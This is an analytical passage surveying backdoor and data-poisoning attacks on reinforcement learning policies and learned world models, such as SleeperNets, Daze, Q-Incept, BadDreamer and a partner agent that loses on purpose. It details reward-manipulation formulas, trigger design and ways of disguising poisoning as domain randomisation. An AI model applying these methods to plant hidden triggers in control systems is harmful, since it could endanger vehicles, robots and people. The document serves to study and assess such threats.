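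The attacker adds the trigger only in states whose attack value is among the highest seen so far. In the invented signal example from the previous section, the attack value of a main-road green is 3.95 when the side queue is long. It is zero when the queue is short, because a main-road green is already the best action there. A BadRL attacker would therefore concentrate on long side queues, both when poisoning training and when showing the trigger in operation. Cui and colleagues report success after poisoning 0.003 per cent of training steps, about an eighth of the TrojDRL figure.

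In exchange, the attacker needs more knowledge. To estimate the Q-values, the attacker must first practise in a simulator of the same task. Cui and colleagues suggest that someone targeting a self-driving system could collect data with their own vehicles in a similar area. Rathbun and colleagues consider this access unlikely when a developer trains on a private task. They also point out that BadRL needs the gradients of the victim's policy network to tailor the trigger. These gradients show how the network's outputs respond to small changes, and an outsider wouldn't normally have them.

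### Why a fixed reward can fail

Both attacks use a reward of fixed size, which ignores what happens after the target action. Suppose the attacker wants a car to swerve when it sees the trigger, but swerving causes a crash that lowers the later return by 20, while braking leads to a later return of 0. Even if the attacker adds a false reward of 5 for swerving and deducts 5 for braking, braking still has the higher return. The table compares this fixed reward with the one in SleeperNets, which takes the later return into account.

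| Action at the trigger | Later return | Fixed reward | Total | SleeperNets reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve (target) | −20 | +5 | −15 | +21 | +1 |
| Brake | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the fixed reward to 11 would work here, because swerving would total −9 and braking −11. But a larger reward can spoil normal driving. Suppose that every step on the road costs 0.1, to discourage delay, and that the attacker marks one step in a hundred. A policy that has learned to swerve at the trigger now earns about +0.01 per step on average instead of −0.1. This rewards it for taking a longer route, because a longer journey contains more marked steps. (The crash limits this if it ends the journey, but a less drastic target action would not.)

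Rathbun and colleagues used two small tasks to prove that this weakness is general. In the first, the alternative to the target action leads to a state where the policy can keep collecting the false reward. Raising the reward also makes the alternative more attractive, so no amount is enough to make the policy prefer the target action. In the second, the false rewards make a slow route to the finish look better than a fast one.

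The same problem appeared when they applied TrojDRL's weak version to Car Racing, a simple racing game in which the target action was a right turn. With a smaller false reward, the attack succeeded 18.1 per cent of the time and the policy kept 96.2 per cent of the clean return. A larger false reward raised success to 73.0 per cent but cut the return to 26.6 per cent of the clean level, a drop any developer would notice. Success rates with the larger reward also varied widely between training runs.

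### Making the reward depend on the future

SleeperNets removes the future from the calculation. At a marked step, the attacker sets the reward to

1 − γV(s′) for the target action, and

0 − γV(s′) for any other action,

where V(s′) is the return the policy can expect from the next state. When the learning algorithm works out the value of the action, it adds γV(s′) back as usual, and the two terms cancel. The target action is then worth exactly 1 and every other action 0, whatever happens next. In the table, swerving receives a false reward of 21, which offsets the crash and leaves 1.

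The attacker also adjusts the reward of the step before the trigger. Without this correction, the policy might learn to seek out or avoid the states that lead to marked ones. The attacker subtracts the discounted value of the marked state and adds the value the same state would have without the trigger, so the earlier action keeps the value it had before the attack.

Rathbun and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal in the altered task's marked states if and only if it always takes the target action there. They also proved that a policy is optimal in the unmarked states if and only if it is optimal in the original task. A learner that solves the altered task perfectly therefore meets both of the attacker's objectives.

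The theorems assume that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the true values. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack still works if the trigger is merely rare in training. The attacker can estimate the values. However, neural networks usually do not reach the optimal policy, so experiments are needed to measure how well the attack works in practice.

### Acting during a step or after an episode

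How well an attacker can estimate V(s′) depends on when the attacker intervenes. During each step, an inner-loop attacker sees the current state, adds the trigger, observes the policy's action and immediately changes the reward, without knowing what will happen next. TrojDRL and BadRL work this way.

An outer-loop attacker alters the records of an episode (one complete run of the task) after it has finished but before the learning algorithm uses them. If the car crashed three steps after a swerve, the attacker can see the crash and add up the discounted rewards that followed the swerve. SleeperNets uses that sum as its estimate of V(s′).

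Rathbun and colleagues argue that both kinds of attacker need the same level of access to the training machine. In a large pipeline, though, they may work in different places. An inner-loop attacker has to control the connection between simulator and policy at every step, while an outer-loop attacker could tamper with the storage that holds finished episodes. *BAFFLE* (2022), which plants backdoors in recorded datasets for offline training, notes that attacks on online training often assume access to the environment or the training process, and this is true of outer-loop attacks too. Another attack, Daze, works inside the simulator and does not change the rewards.

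### SleeperNets in a driving task

In Highway Merge, a simplified driving simulation, a car should move left to make room for a vehicle joining the highway. The policy sees small greyscale images. Rathbun and colleagues used a 6-by-6-pixel checkerboard at the top of the image as the trigger and moving right as the target action. With a poisoning rate of at most 0.5 per cent, SleeperNets reached an attack success rate of 100 per cent, and the policy kept 99.0 per cent of the clean return. The attack success rate was 57.2 per cent for TrojDRL and 0.2 per cent for BadRL.

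Rathbun and colleagues' comparison puts the two older attacks, TrojDRL and BadRL, at a disadvantage. They did not let TrojDRL change the policy's actions, and they gave BadRL a hand-made trigger instead of a tailored one. They did this to compare how the three attacks change rewards, but the results don't show how the full versions of TrojDRL and BadRL would have performed.

Highway Merge is also weak evidence for the value-dependent reward, because SleeperNets reached 100 per cent success there without the future-value term at marked steps when the constant reward was large enough. Outer-loop access and the correction of the preceding reward presumably explain that result. In Car Racing, which is a better test of the term, success was 22 to 23 per cent without it and 97 to 100 per cent with it at full strength.

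The researchers measured success by adding the trigger to every observation in recordings of normal episodes and calculating how likely the policy was to choose the target action, so the 100 per cent figure is not a crash rate.

SleeperNets also reached poisoning rates as low as 0.001 per cent in Breakout and 0.0006 per cent in a Bitcoin-trading task. The attacker measured the attack's success rate throughout training and poisoned further steps only when it fell below 100 per cent. Such low rates depend on continuous access to the policy as well as to its data.

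### Keeping false rewards within the normal range

A false reward of 21 would stand out in a system like DriveRL, where a single step can earn little more than 0.5. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledged in *SleeperNets* that their false rewards could grow without limit and that a search for outliers might catch them. In a later paper, *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) found that SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards between −5 and +6 in the game Q\*bert, where genuine rewards range from 0 to 1, so a simple range check would flag them. Many training programs also clip or rescale rewards automatically, which can weaken such an attack even if no one detects it.

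If the attacker in the swerving example can use only rewards between −1 and 1, the best choice is +1 for swerving and −1 for braking. The total reward is then −19 for swerving and −1 for braking, so the policy learns to brake. Forcing the policy to swerve more often, as in the strong version of TrojDRL, does not help because the policy then experiences the crash more often.

The 2025 attack, Q-Incept, changes the recorded action instead. After an episode, the attacker finds a step where the policy took a sensible action, such as braking, and the outcome was good. The attacker adds the trigger to the observation and changes the recorded action from "brake" to "swerve". The record now shows a swerve followed by a good outcome, without the crash that swerving could have caused. The attacker also adds the trigger to steps where another action turned out badly, so that the alternatives to the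 target action look worse. To find suitable steps, the attacker trains a separate network to estimate Q-values from the victim's records.

In the action attack by Liu and Lai in the previous section, the attacker replaces a command before it reaches the environment. In Q-Incept, the environment carries out the action the policy chose, and the attacker falsifies only the training record. A developer who kept a separate log of the commands sent to the simulator could therefore find the altered steps by comparing that log with the training record.

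When all attacks were confined to the normal range of rewards, Q-Incept reached 61.6 per cent success in Highway Merge, compared with 1.5 per cent for SleeperNets and 1.2 per cent for TrojDRL. This required a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, twenty times the limit in the earlier SleeperNets test, and the result varied considerably between training runs. In Safety Car, a simulated robot car that must reach a goal, Q-Incept succeeded every time at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent.

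Rathbun and colleagues suggest three reasons why Highway Merge was harder to backdoor. All its rewards are positive, so the attacker cannot impose a real penalty for ignoring the trigger. A crash ends the episode at once, so the target action loses the agent a lot of reward. Agents also learn the task quickly. The researchers suggest that a task's design might limit backdoors. Limits on rewards alone are less reassuring, because an attack can succeed within them in other tasks.

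### Adjusting the reward during training

The attacker still has to choose the strength of the false reward, and the right strength varies with the task and the stage of training. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, tested TrojDRL's fixed reward on 38 backdoors in six control tasks and found no single value that worked for all of them. Their own attack adjusts the false reward during training, lowering it when the policy falls behind on its normal task and raising it when the policy doesn't respond to the trigger often enough. The attack also waits until normal learning has begun, because a backdoor is usually easier to learn than the task and could otherwise dominate early training.

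Ma, Zhou and colleagues compared the reward rules in 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm. UNIDOOR's average attack success rate was 85.0 per cent, against 57.6 per cent for TrojDRL's rule, and its normal performance was slightly better. The comparison did not include SleeperNets, and none of the tasks involved driving on a road. On three simulated robots, replacing the adaptive reward with a fixed one cut UNIDOOR's success rate from 88.8 to 1.1 per cent.

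UNIDOOR also writes the target action into some of the records. This matters most for continuous actions, such as setting a steering angle, because a policy rarely produces the exact target angle by chance. Without this step, success on the robots fell to 42.1 per cent.

The attack was less successful when the policy had already learned its task. Across six control tasks with one backdoor each, success averaged 75 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for an untrained policy. Ma, Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to a trained network's reduced ability to learn new behaviour. An attacker who can reach only the final stage of training may therefore find it harder to plant a backdoor, though doing so was still feasible in most of these tests.

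The attacks described so far teach the policy to respond to the trigger at one step, but an attacker can repeat the trigger to cause lasting harm. In the Lunar Lander simulation, a poisoned policy averaged 238 points without the trigger. With the trigger continuously present, it failed every landing and averaged −859, far worse than random actions. With another kind of backdoor, a single trigger switches the policy to a new course of behaviour, such as driving to a hospital instead of a school. Ma, Zhou and colleagues note that this kind requires a network with memory and gives the attacker less control over individual actions.

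### Choosing a trigger

*TooBadRL* (2025) optimises when the trigger appears, which parts of the observation it changes and what values it gives them. In tests on nine environments with three learning algorithms, its success rates with PPO included 99.94 per cent on Acrobot, a swinging two-part arm, and 98.33 per cent on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Normal performance stayed close to that of clean policies. Both success rates are higher than UNIDOOR's averages on the same tasks, but the two sets of experiments used different backdoors, so the difference does not measure the trigger's contribution.

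A trigger that works in a simulator may be impossible to produce on a road. In the SleeperNets version of Safety Car, the trigger made the sensors report four vases around the car, although the environment contained only one. An attacker could not create this reading with real objects and would have to falsify the sensor data during operation. Some traffic experiments instead use another vehicle's movements as the trigger, and an attacker could reproduce those by driving.

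*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) studies attacks on real robots, which combine several kinds of input. An attacker may be able to change what a robot's camera sees but not its other readings. The paper's attack, DGBA, uses a generative image model to design triggers that an attacker can print. On a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, it consistently outperformed earlier backdoor attacks. This test is stronger evidence of a physical threat than one that uses a pattern of pixels in a simulator, but it does not show that the attack would work on a car in traffic.

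### Do safety constraints prevent backdoors?

Some developers train policies under an explicit safety constraint. The policy receives a reward for progress and a cost for each dangerous event, and it must maximise the return while keeping the expected total cost below a limit. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PNAct*, tested whether a policy that normally respects such a limit could contain a backdoor that makes it exceed the limit.

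The attacker first trains two reference policies, a safe one under the constraint and an unsafe one that only maximises reward. The attacker then trains the final policy to imitate the unsafe reference when the trigger is present and the safe one otherwise. In each case, a second term in the training objective pushes the policy away from the other reference. In the tasks, simulated robots had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and the trigger was a particular arrangement of five vases.

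In one test with a simple robot called Point, the poisoned policy's average cost was 22.9 without the trigger and 55.2 with it, against a limit of 25, while the reward rose slightly. A clean policy from the same constrained training method had costs of 28.2 without the trigger and 31.4 with it, so the vases alone do not explain the increase. Without the trigger, the poisoned policy looked safer than the clean one. Of 45 combinations of robot, training method and trigger frequency, 40 met all of the researchers' criteria for an effective and stealthy backdoor. Costs varied widely between episodes, so a single dangerous episode would not have revealed the trigger.

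The constraint did not prevent the backdoor in most of these tests. However, the attacker controlled the training and applied the constraint only through the safe reference policy, a situation similar to buying a policy from a dishonest supplier. Guo and colleagues did not test whether a developer's own constrained training would resist poisoned data.

Such training might still allow dangerous behaviour that is rare enough, because the limit applies to the average cost. The cost was 22.9 without the trigger and 55.2 with it, so the average stays below the limit of 25 if the trigger appears in fewer than about 6.5 per cent of episodes. In that test, the trigger appeared in roughly one episode in five, which would have put the average at about 29, above the limit, unless the attacker also falsified the costs.

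Using the trigger less often generally weakened the attack. When it appeared in about one episode in 25, three of the nine combinations no longer produced an effective backdoor. But the Point robot's backdoor still worked, with a cost of 15.8 without the trigger and 38.3 with it. The average over all its episodes would be about 17, so a developer who checked only that figure would conclude the policy was safe.

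## Compromised simulators and learned world models

The backdoor attacks described so far require at least read access to the rewards. A company that supplies only a simulator may not have that access. MuJoCo and PyBullet, two physics simulators common in robotics research, take an action and return the next state, and the customer's own code then calculates the reward. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, showed that a dishonest supplier can still plant a backdoor. Their attack, Daze, works without reading or changing any reward, and the attacker does not need to know the customer's training task.

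### How Daze punishes without changing rewards

The attacker starts with an accurate simulator and adds a layer of code between the learner's actions and the physics. Most of the time, this layer passes every action through unchanged. At a small share of steps, it adds the trigger to the observation it returns, and the learner's next action determines what follows:

- If the learner takes the target action, the layer discards it, removes the trigger and returns the same state again. The learner then chooses an action as usual.
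- If the learner takes any other action, the layer discards that too and feeds random actions to the physics for several steps, whatever the learner does. It marks the observations during this "dazed" spell, for instance with visual noise.

The physics stays accurate throughout, and the customer's code calculates the rewards correctly. But a dazed car is under random control, so it drifts out of its lane or hits something and earns low rewards. The learner finds that taking the target action when the trigger appears prevents this.

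In the invented signal example, suppose the trigger is again a side-road count of 99 and the target action is a main-road green. Under the best policy, the return is −19.47 from a short side queue and −20.53 from a long one. If the signal does not give a main-road green when the trigger appears, and the simulator then picks greens at random for the next eight steps, the return falls to −24.20 from a short queue or −27.20 from a long one. If the signal does give a main-road green, the simulation continues as though the trigger had never appeared. A single random step would lower the return from a short queue by only 0.03, so the random greens have to continue for longer to have much effect.

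In Daze, the simulator never carries out the target action at the trigger. Giving the main road a green light while a long queue waits on the side road is normally a mistake, but the queue never grows as a result during training. A car could similarly learn to accelerate at a trigger without ever crashing as a result during training. TrojDRL's fixed reward, by contrast, had to outweigh the reward lost in such a crash.

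In practice, obeying the trigger can lower the learner's return, because the repeated state uses up one of its steps and the customer's code will usually score that step. If the code scored it as an ordinary main-road green at a long queue, the return would be −24.47 instead of −20.53, which is still better than the −27.20 for ignoring the trigger.

### What the theorems guarantee

Daze depends on random control being worse than sensible control. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy reasonable if, in every state s,

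V(s) > the average of Q(s, a) over all actions a,

where V(s) is again the policy's expected return from s. In other words, letting the policy choose must be better than choosing one action at random. They assume that for any policy that fails this test somewhere, there is a reasonable policy that earns a higher return from every state.

The assumption excludes tasks with any situation where acting at random is as good as any other choice, such as picking between two equally long routes. The researchers argue that Daze should usually work in those tasks too, because the vehicle will later reach a state where random actions do harm. Driving fits the assumption well, since a car steered at random soon leaves its lane. The assumption is less suited to a traffic signal at an empty crossing, where changing the lights at random delays no one until cars arrive.

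Under this assumption, they proved two theorems about the altered task that the malicious simulator presents. First, an optimal policy for the altered task takes the target action whenever the trigger appears or, for continuous actions such as steering, comes within a tolerance that the attacker sets. Second, the same policy is also optimal in the original task whenever the trigger is absent. A perfect learner would therefore acquire the backdoor without losing any benign return.

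As with SleeperNets, the theorems do not guarantee that a real learner will find such a policy. Rathbun and colleagues reason that learning algorithms maximise return and will therefore also achieve the attacker's goal, but their own tests show that this can fail. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they varied the length of the random spells. When a wrong action led to at most two random steps, the attack succeeded 25 to 40 per cent of the time. With spells of up to 16 steps, it succeeded 86 to 94 per cent of the time. The theorems apply to both short and long spells, so the difference comes from how neural networks learn.

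Like the SleeperNets proofs, these assume that the trigger never occurs naturally, and they require the same of the marks on dazed observations.

### Results in simulation

The main tests used PPO, with five training runs per task. Three tasks came from MuJoCo: Half Cheetah (a running robot), Hopper, and Reacher (a two-jointed arm). In these tasks, the trigger was an extra number attached to the observation, and the target action set every motor command to −1, which made the robots fall or stop moving. An action counted as a success if every command was within 0.2 of the target. Two other tasks, Intersection and Waiter, used wheeled robots with simulated depth cameras.

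| Task | Attack success | Benign return | Return without poisoning | Steps in a dazed spell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 | 2.0% |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 | 0.3% |
| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 | 0.19% |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 226.7 | 238.4 | 2.3% |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 392.7 | 441.3 | 1.7% |

Rathbun and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 1 per cent for every task, but this counts only the training steps in which the trigger appeared. With the dazed steps included, Daze interfered with about 3.3 per cent of training steps in Intersection.

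Intersection is the closest of the five tasks to road traffic. A robot must wait for another robot to clear a crossing and then drive through. It earns rewards for progress and for reaching the far side. It loses 100 for a collision and 5 for each step it spends in the crossing before the other robot has crossed. The trigger is a plus-shaped object in view, and the target action is driving forward at full speed.

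For comparison, the researchers adapted SleeperNets to continuous actions as SleeperNets-C. In Intersection, its success rate was 99.8 per cent, higher than Daze's, but the benign return fell to 158.6, a drop that a developer would probably notice. The standard deviation of that return was 137.7, so the damage varied widely. On the three MuJoCo tasks, SleeperNets-C never exceeded 7.5 per cent success, which may be due more to the adaptation than to any general weakness of reward poisoning. In four Atari games, where SleeperNets needed no adaptation, it succeeded every time, and Daze succeeded 97.6 to 99.9 per cent of the time.

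The learning algorithm also affected the results. With TD3, an algorithm for continuous control, Daze reached at least 99.5 per cent on all three MuJoCo tasks. With DQN, which estimates Q-values, Daze reached only 74.1 per cent in the game Breakout when the trigger appeared in 0.3 per cent of steps, and 90.1 per cent when it appeared in 1 per cent.

### From the simulator to physical robots

The researchers then ran the poisoned policies on real robots. For Intersection, they used two small, wheeled TurtleBot2 robots and hung a foam plus sign in front of the poisoned one. In their videos, the poisoned robot waits and crosses safely when the foam is absent, but when it is present, the robot begins to stop, then drives on and hits the other robot. Speed recordings from two runs show the poisoned robot accelerating forward and almost never turning. In Waiter, a larger robot had to carry a ball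 on a plate to a table. With the foam in view, it turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

Rathbun and colleagues believe this was the first time that a backdoor in a reinforcement learning policy had caused harmful behaviour on robotic hardware. Their experiment shows that a backdoor planted in a simulator can still work on a physical wheeled robot with a camera. To help the backdoor transfer, they applied domain randomisation to the trigger, slightly varying its position, size and pixel values during training.

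The tests are weak evidence of how often such an attack would work on a car. The researchers did not report a success rate for the physical robots, and the 92.3 per cent for Intersection comes from simulation. They also built the laboratory to match the simulator closely, with the same dimensions and flat walls that hid the background. A road has changing light, clutter and far more kinds of traffic, and a car usually combines several sensors. Unlike the robots, some cars also have a separate safety layer, such as Waymo's, that could block a move into an occupied crossing.

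### Why the interference can look like domain randomisation

An attacker could hide each part of Daze among the variations that developers introduce through domain randomisation. A dazed period resembles disturbances deliberately added to the actions, and the marks on dazed images resemble sensor noise. The trigger can pass for a camera fault. Rathbun and colleagues noticed that bright objects made their real depth camera return blocks of zeros, and a simulator could plausibly reproduce this fault.

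The scale of modern training also helps the attacker. If Daze interfered with DriveRL's 196,608 simulated worlds at the same rate as in Intersection, about 6,500 of them would show a trigger or a dazed spell at any moment. Nobody could watch them all, and any that an engineer happened to see would look like a routine disturbance. Dazed spells also become rarer as the policy learns to obey, so there are fewer to find late in training.

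Unlike ordinary domain randomisation, Daze depends on how the learner responds to a particular image. Control becomes random only when the learner sees the trigger and takes an action other than the target action. That pattern should appear in the training records, but a developer would have to find it without knowing the trigger or the target action. Rathbun and colleagues did not test whether an engineer or a detection program could do so. They recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code a developer can read, though they accept that code review can miss things.

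### Backdoors in learned world models

A learned world model is harder to inspect than a coded simulator because its rules are spread across network weights. An attacker can alter these rules by poisoning the recordings the model learns from, or by supplying a finished model. The four attacks discussed below appeared between June and September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check them.

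Many learned world models compress each observation into a latent state, a short list of numbers, and predict how that state changes after an action. The danger from a compromised model depends on how the controller uses it. A policy can train on futures the model predicts, a planner can compare predicted futures at every step while the vehicle is moving, and a trained policy may take the latent state as its input.

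### Training a policy inside a poisoned model

*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) studies the case of a developer who downloads a poisoned world model and trains a new policy inside it. The developer uses clean data and their own rewards, and the trigger never appears during this training. The world model is a Dreamer-type model, so the policy trains entirely on imagined states.

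The attacker chooses an "anchor", a latent state z\* that a clean policy would normally visit, and a low-value "trap" state z′. The attacker then trains the model so that

e(image with trigger) ≈ z\*

f(z\*, target action) ≈ z\*

f(z\*, any other action) ≈ z′

f(z′, any action) ≈ z′

Here e is the encoder, which turns an image into a latent state, and f predicts the next latent state. Inside this model, the target action keeps the policy at the anchor, while every other action leads to the trap, from which it cannot escape. A policy trained in the model therefore learns to take the target action at the anchor. In operation, the trigger makes the encoder produce the anchor state, and the policy responds with the target action. As in Daze, the attacker makes the other actions lead to bad states without changing any rewards, but here the policy never has to see the trigger during training.

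Riaño and colleagues tested the attack on simulated walking and running robots. The table gives the average return of policies trained inside clean and poisoned models.

| Task | Clean model | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Joints under control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 957.8 | 961.3 | 41.9 | 6 of 6 |
| Cheetah, running | 874.4 | 860.6 | 0.7 | 6 of 6 |
| Quadruped, walking | 697.4 | 519.1 | 208.9 | 8 of 12 |
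| Walker, running | 490.7 | 445.2 | 40.2 | 4 of 6 |

The trigger was a red patch in the image. It hardly affected policies from clean models, so the patch alone does not explain the collapse. The quadruped lost a quarter of its normal return even without the trigger, so a careful developer might have rejected that model.

In the last row, the attacker had prepared the model for walking, but the developer trained the policy to run. Four joints followed the target and the other two moved almost exactly the opposite way, but the return still collapsed. An attacker can therefore ruin a task without knowing the developer's rewards, but may not be able to control the exact movement.

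This attack works only if the finished policy keeps the poisoned encoder. When the researchers left out the training that linked the trigger to the anchor, the trigger had almost no effect (the return was 942 with the trigger and 952 without it). A developer who used the world model only to generate practice scenes, and gave the policy its own camera network, would probably avoid this attack.

### Planning with a poisoned model in operation

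A planner uses the world model while the vehicle is moving. At each step, it samples many action sequences, runs them through the model, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost and samples again near them. After several rounds, it carries out the first action of the best sequence and starts over. The planner doesn't train a policy on the poisoned model, so the attacker has to alter the predicted costs.

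Riaño and colleagues poisoned the world model by training it against an imitation of the planner's search, adjusting its predictions until a search that started from a triggered image chose a sequence beginning with the target action. They tested four simulated tasks: reaching with an arm, moving between two rooms, pushing an object and handling a cube. Without the trigger, the poisoned models succeeded in 67 to 87 per cent of episodes, compared with 72 to 90 per cent for clean models. With the trigger, their success fell to between 1 and 29 per cent.

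The effect lasted only while the trigger was present. In the reaching task, the trigger appeared for 100 steps in the middle of an episode. The arm moved in the target direction during those steps, then returned to its goal and completed the task every time.

Disrupting the planner was easier than steering it. When the researchers removed the part of the training aimed at the planner's search, the actions no longer followed the target, but still only 4 per cent of triggered episodes succeeded. A faint pattern that changed each pixel by at most about 3 per cent of its range also worked as a trigger, but average success without the trigger fell to 45 per cent and varied greatly between training runs.

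An attacker can also damage planning without a trigger. *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack from *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026). The attack poisons the data that a user collects to adapt a world model to a new task. It aims to degrade planning in general while keeping the model's predictions close to those of a clean one. The attacker needs access to the user's data rather than control over the supplied model.

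### Steering an unchanged policy or planner

In the TrojanWorld attack, the attacker supplies a world model together with a policy or planner that works normally. Huang and colleagues froze the policy or planner and retrained only the world model. For a policy, they adjusted the model's latent state at the trigger until the policy responded with the target action. For a planner, they adjusted the predicted scores until action sequences that began with the target action ranked above the strongest alternatives. The training also kept decisions on ordinary images close to the original ones.

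The attacker in TrojanWorld knows exactly which policy or planner will use the model, whereas the attacker in *When the World Lies* has to prepare for a policy that the victim has not yet trained. TrojanWorld therefore shows what a corrupted latent state can do to a finished policy, but it does not show that new policies would learn bad behaviour from the model.

The trigger was a magenta sphere in the simulated scene, visible for about 16 per cent of each episode. The tasks included walking, opening a drawer and pushing a button. Huang and colleagues measured the average distance between the action taken and the target action, where zero is a perfect match. On two standard control tasks, the distance while the sphere was visible was 0.957 for a clean Dreamer-type agent and 0.030 for the poisoned one. The poisoned agent's normal return hardly changed.

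Many of the poisoned policies also continued to take the target action after the sphere had gone. On the same two tasks, the distance rose only to 0.138. The policies did this because training also rewarded the target action in the steps after the trigger. When the researchers removed that reward in one task, the distance after the trigger rose from 0.008 to 0.799.

Memory also made a large difference. Dreamer agents carry a running summary of everything they have seen, so a brief trigger can affect many later decisions. TD-MPC2, which plans from only a few recent images, scored 0.217 during the trigger but 0.866 afterwards, almost the same as a clean agent. Its task performance fell by about 18 per cent, but by 99.8 per cent on one task when the sphere stayed in view throughout. A car passes a roadside object in a second or two, so a backdoor would be much more dangerous if its effects outlasted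 the trigger.

These results come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The trigger appeared in 30 per cent of the retraining data, far above the rates in the earlier backdoor studies. The researchers evaluated each condition over only ten episodes, all in simulation, without real lighting or camera faults. The attack was also sensitive to the trigger's position. In a drawer-opening task, moving the sphere by two centimetres raised the distance from 0.31 to between 0.36 and 0.51.

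### A driving model that makes a rider disappear

Unlike the world-model experiments described so far, *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) involved driving. It attacked VaViM, an open-source world model that predicts the next images from a car's front camera. A second network, VaVAM, uses VaViM's internal representation of the future to plan the car's path.

The researchers took eight-frame clips from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded driving, and edited an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames. They left the last four frames, which the model learns to predict, unchanged, with no rider. From these clips, the model learned that a yellow rider vanishes and leaves the road clear. Its output looked normal because the frames it learned to predict were all genuine recordings. The poisoned models scored slightly better than the clean one on image quality and ordinary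 path prediction.

VaVAM learned from recorded human driving, and the attacker did not alter the recorded paths. The table shows the results for inputs that contained a rider or bicycle. A path counted as unsafe if it continued forward when the car should have yielded.

| World model | Object in view | Object missing from prediction | Unsafe path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yellow rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
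| 2.5% poisoned | Yellow rider | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned | Yellow rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| 5% poisoned | Blue rider | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| 5% poisoned | Yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

The backdoor works best when the rider is visible in all four input frames, as in the first three rows. At 5 per cent poisoning, the rate for both failures fell from 86.2 to 64.8 per cent when the tests also included clips where the rider appeared in only some frames.

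The backdoor also affected objects other than its trigger. The model with 5 per cent poisoning made about a third of blue riders disappear. The study gives no matching figure for a clean model, but clean models lost only 18.8 per cent of yellow riders, so the attack probably caused at least some of the blue riders' disappearances. This makes the model dangerous even when no attacker is present, but it also means a defender could discover the problem by testing with ordinary cyclists.

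Shuai and colleagues measured contamination of a downstream driving module, but only in a limited sense. They compared VaVAM's planned path with the response that the scene required, without letting the car move or other road users react, so the study has no collision rate. A path that ended only 1.0 units ahead (presumably metres) could count as unsafe, so a car that braked but did not stop at once might have failed. The test set also appears to have been small. The paper lists 28 held-out clips with the trigger for the 5 per cent setting, while most of the percentages for the yellow rider would fit a set of 80.

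VaVAM also learned by imitation, not by reinforcement learning, and it kept using the poisoned world model while driving. Its mistakes came from that model's false predictions, so they do not show that a policy would remain unsafe after a developer replaced the world model with a clean one.

### Policies trained on a poisoned model's output

A poisoned world model could do lasting harm to a driving policy trained on scenes it generated, even if the policy later drove without it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, argue that one poisoned generator could produce many poisoned trajectories and contaminate policies whose developers never handled the original poisoned data. They cite studies of generative models in which poisoned examples caused failures on particular prompts, but they did not measure the effect on a driving policy.

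Suppose a policy were trained by reinforcement learning inside the BadDreamer model. Whenever a yellow rider approached, the rider would vanish from the simulation, no collision would follow, and the policy would earn its usual reward for making progress. The policy could then learn not to slow down for yellow riders, even though the reward code was correct. It would behave the same way once deployed in a car, even if the car did not use the world model.

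How well the policy learned not to brake for yellow riders would depend on how often they appeared in the generated scenes. If they were rare, the policy might learn to brake for them too, because most of the other riders it encountered would not vanish. The attacker would then need to make the trigger common in the training scenes, and a developer would be more likely to notice it. None of the experiments described here tested this. Riaño and colleagues came closest by training policies inside a poisoned model, but they used simulated robots and the policies kept the model's encoder.

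Liu and colleagues also warn about world models that check whether an action is safe. A confident but false prediction can make a dangerous action appear safe. The same problem could affect the tests that Waymo and Baidu run in their world models. If a world model erased certain riders, the software could drive straight at them and the test would record no collision.

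## Attacks through partner agents, supplied components and finished weights

A developer can write correct reward code and train in an untampered simulator but still end up with a poisoned policy. An attacker can act through another agent in the training environment, tamper with a software library that the training program uses, or change the finished weights. These attacks leave the developer's own datasets and reward code unchanged, although a tampered library may alter a reward after the code calculates it.

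### A training partner that loses on purpose

Developers who train a policy alongside other agents often download another policy to act as opponent or teammate. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, showed that such a partner can plant a backdoor through its ordinary moves. In their attack, SCAB (for "supply-chain backdoor"), the partner has the same access as an honest one. It receives its own observations and chooses its own actions, but it cannot read or change the victim's observations, rewards or weights.

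The attacker prepares three networks in advance. One plays to win. Another tries to lose as fast as possible from any position: in Pong it avoids the ball, and in Boxing it moves its head into the victim's fist. The third is a detector, which infers the victim's last action from changes on the screen and was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time. During the victim's training, the partner mostly plays to win, but occasionally it does the following:

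1. It performs the trigger by standing still for four steps.
2. It uses the detector to check whether the victim responds with the target actions, which in the main tests were also four steps of standing still.
3. If the victim does so, the partner loses on purpose until it has given away a set amount of reward. If not, it goes back to playing normally.

The victim's reward code correctly counts the points the partner gives away. Because the discounted return includes later rewards, those points also make having stood still earlier look more valuable.

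Liu and colleagues tested 12 combinations of game, learning algorithm and network. The attack success rate ranged from 31.4 per cent in Pong to 91.3 per cent in Boxing, the only result above 90 per cent. The victim in that Boxing test used a network with long-term memory. With the same game and algorithm but no long-term memory, the success rate was 35.0 per cent, presumably because the victim could not easily connect the trigger with a reward that came much later.

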